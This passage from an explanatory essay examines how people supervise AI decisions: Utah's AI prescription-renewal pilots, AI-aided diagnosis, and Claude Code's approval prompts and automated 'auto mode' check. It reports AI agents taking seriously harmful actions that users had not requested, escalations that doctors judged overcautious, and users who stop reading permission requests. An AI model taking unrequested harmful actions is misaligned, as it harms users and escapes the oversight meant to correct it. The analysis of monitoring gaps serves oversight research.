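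A patient first proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds renewal appropriate, it can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. The list of medicines it may renew still includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

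The AI must pass a case to a doctor when the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. These doctors need a Utah licence but can work remotely. The arrangement could therefore help a county with no doctors of its own, though it would not provide anyone to examine the patient in person.

Authority passes to the AI in stages. Utah has since used a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

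| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctors review every renewal before it is issued, for 250 patients | Doctors approve every prescription before it is issued, for 100 patients |
| 2 | Doctors review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review prescriptions daily after they are issued, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

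Rare errors could go unnoticed in any supervised period. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 29% chance of seriously harming none of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients.

The agreement also openly separates formal authority from real authority. Utah promises not to take certain enforcement action against a clinician who relies on the AI, does not deal directly with the patient, and serves only as the named prescriber. In the later stages, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who had not considered it. Patients keep their right to sue the company.

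#### Objections and results

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewals often require judgement about overdue tests, side effects and new medicines, so they are not a low-risk administrative task.

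The state refused to suspend the pilot. Its main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal before a pharmacy received it. This answers concerns about the first stage well, but the board's objection applies more strongly to the later stages, when patients may receive the medicine before any doctor has looked at the case.

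TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the pilot's results after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

If the AI performed the same way in the third stage, then out of 1,000 requests it would renew about 65 prescriptions that a doctor would have wanted to know more about. A monthly review of 5–10% of renewals would catch three to seven of them, after the patients had received their medicine.

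That doesn't mean the AI would make 65 errors. State officials told the licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. They also judged the risks in the disagreements to be generally mild. But the doctors relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could have shared its errors.

There is less evidence about whether patients benefit. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had scheduled most outcome measurements for later stages. The five-month results measured agreement between the doctors and the AI rather than benefit to patients.

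Nolla's pilot began more recently and runs until October 2027. The company hopes to give dermatologists more time for patients with more serious conditions. Its AI can choose only from approved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which leaves open whether the system needed the FDA's permission.

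### Deciding without a specialist

Another Utah pilot tests letting a less qualified person decide with an AI's help. For 12 months, dental hygienists will use an AI that reads X-rays, and the pilot will examine whether they can make certain diagnoses without a dentist, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). If the researchers record what the hygienists would have decided alone, the pilot could show whether the AI makes up for some of the training hygienists lack.

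In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, a device that checks photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for damage to the retina without needing a specialist to read them. Patients can lose their sight if nobody notices the damage, and many miss the regular checks they need with an eye specialist. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis.

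In the trial behind the authorisation, the device correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Every patient with a positive result is referred to a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Nobody automatically checks negative results, so about 13 in every 100 people with more than mild disease would go home with advice to return in a year. The disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next test to give them another chance of diagnosis, but a patient with a large clot might not get another chance.

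### Approving software agents

Software companies have far more data on how people supervise an AI that can act. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer, where a bad command could delete files or publish confidential information. Until August 2026, its standard settings required the user to approve each action.

Users give it more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.)

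Experienced users therefore seem to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. A consultant might similarly stop countersigning a junior's routine orders but still ring the ward about an odd test result. But the figures don't show that experience causes the change, because people who had problems with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

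Anthropic argued that users still give its models less freedom than the models can handle. According to The Decoder, part of its evidence was an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Newer models do better, but a 50% success rate justifies delegation only if somebody can spot the failures and undo them.

#### When approval becomes a habit

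Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users had at some point reduced the number of requests by switching off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

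A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading commands, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them if 97% were safe and useful. Anthropic got better evidence by replacing one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with an obviously dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose.

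Attention fades because people must read many harmless requests for each dangerous one. Suppose a developer receives 100 requests a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading each properly takes 20 seconds. The developer must then read for about five and a half hours for every dangerous request. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor, which makes a competing tool. They write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. A hospital that made juniors confirm every AI recommendation, including those for paracetamol, could train them to confirm the clot-dissolving drug without thinking.

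Asking users less often, and about larger decisions, may work better, as the rejection rate for plans suggests. Users appear to have read the plans, though they may have rejected many of them because they wanted something different rather than because the plans were dangerous.

Anthropic responded by transferring most approvals to another AI. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This fallback rule is the opposite of the one on the ward, because it returns authority to a human when the AI is repeatedly blocked. If the user is away, the work waits, which is usually acceptable for software.

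The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a person who reviewed every command as they did would have raised the share caught to just under 90%. A person who saw only a few requests a day might do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

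### What operating records leave out

These records come from real use, as laboratory results often do not, but they cover only the cases that organisations chose to give their AI systems. Utah prudently excluded controlled substances from its renewals and severe cases from its acne pilot, so the agreement rates are weak evidence of how the AI would handle harder cases. An AI that escalates every difficult request could also achieve an excellent record on the requests it handles itself.

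Most of the records also lack a fair comparison. The Swedish mammography trial had a comparison group, but Utah's pilot program has no group of patients whose own doctors handled their renewals. The King Air's pilots would probably have landed safely without Autoland, but nobody can know.

Even a record that compares two groups can mislead. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show which mode had more such harm overall, because the share of sessions flagged may have differed between modes. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, such harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 per 100,000 sessions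 compared with 6.3. Users also chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

Near misses can easily go unrecorded. Doctronic must tell the state about harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who feels dizzy after a renewal may never connect the dizziness with the medicine or report it. Before the Überlingen collision, the air traffic company had for years left one controller alone at night, and a record that counted only collisions would have made this practice look safe.

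Finally, information about a system often comes from the organisation running it. Doctronic supplies the monthly reports on its pilot, and Anthropic published the data supporting its change to Claude Code. First accounts can also be wrong even when nobody has a motive to mislead. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* wrongly attributed the landing to an incapacitated pilot, perhaps because the aircraft was sending automatic emergency messages while its pilots were out of contact. Anyone relying on that report would have counted the flight as a case in which nobody was available to decide.

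Utah has since arranged for a third party to validate Doctronic's data and has started an independent evaluation. Validation can confirm that the company counted its cases correctly, but finding harms missing from its records would require contacting the patients or checking their later hospital visits.
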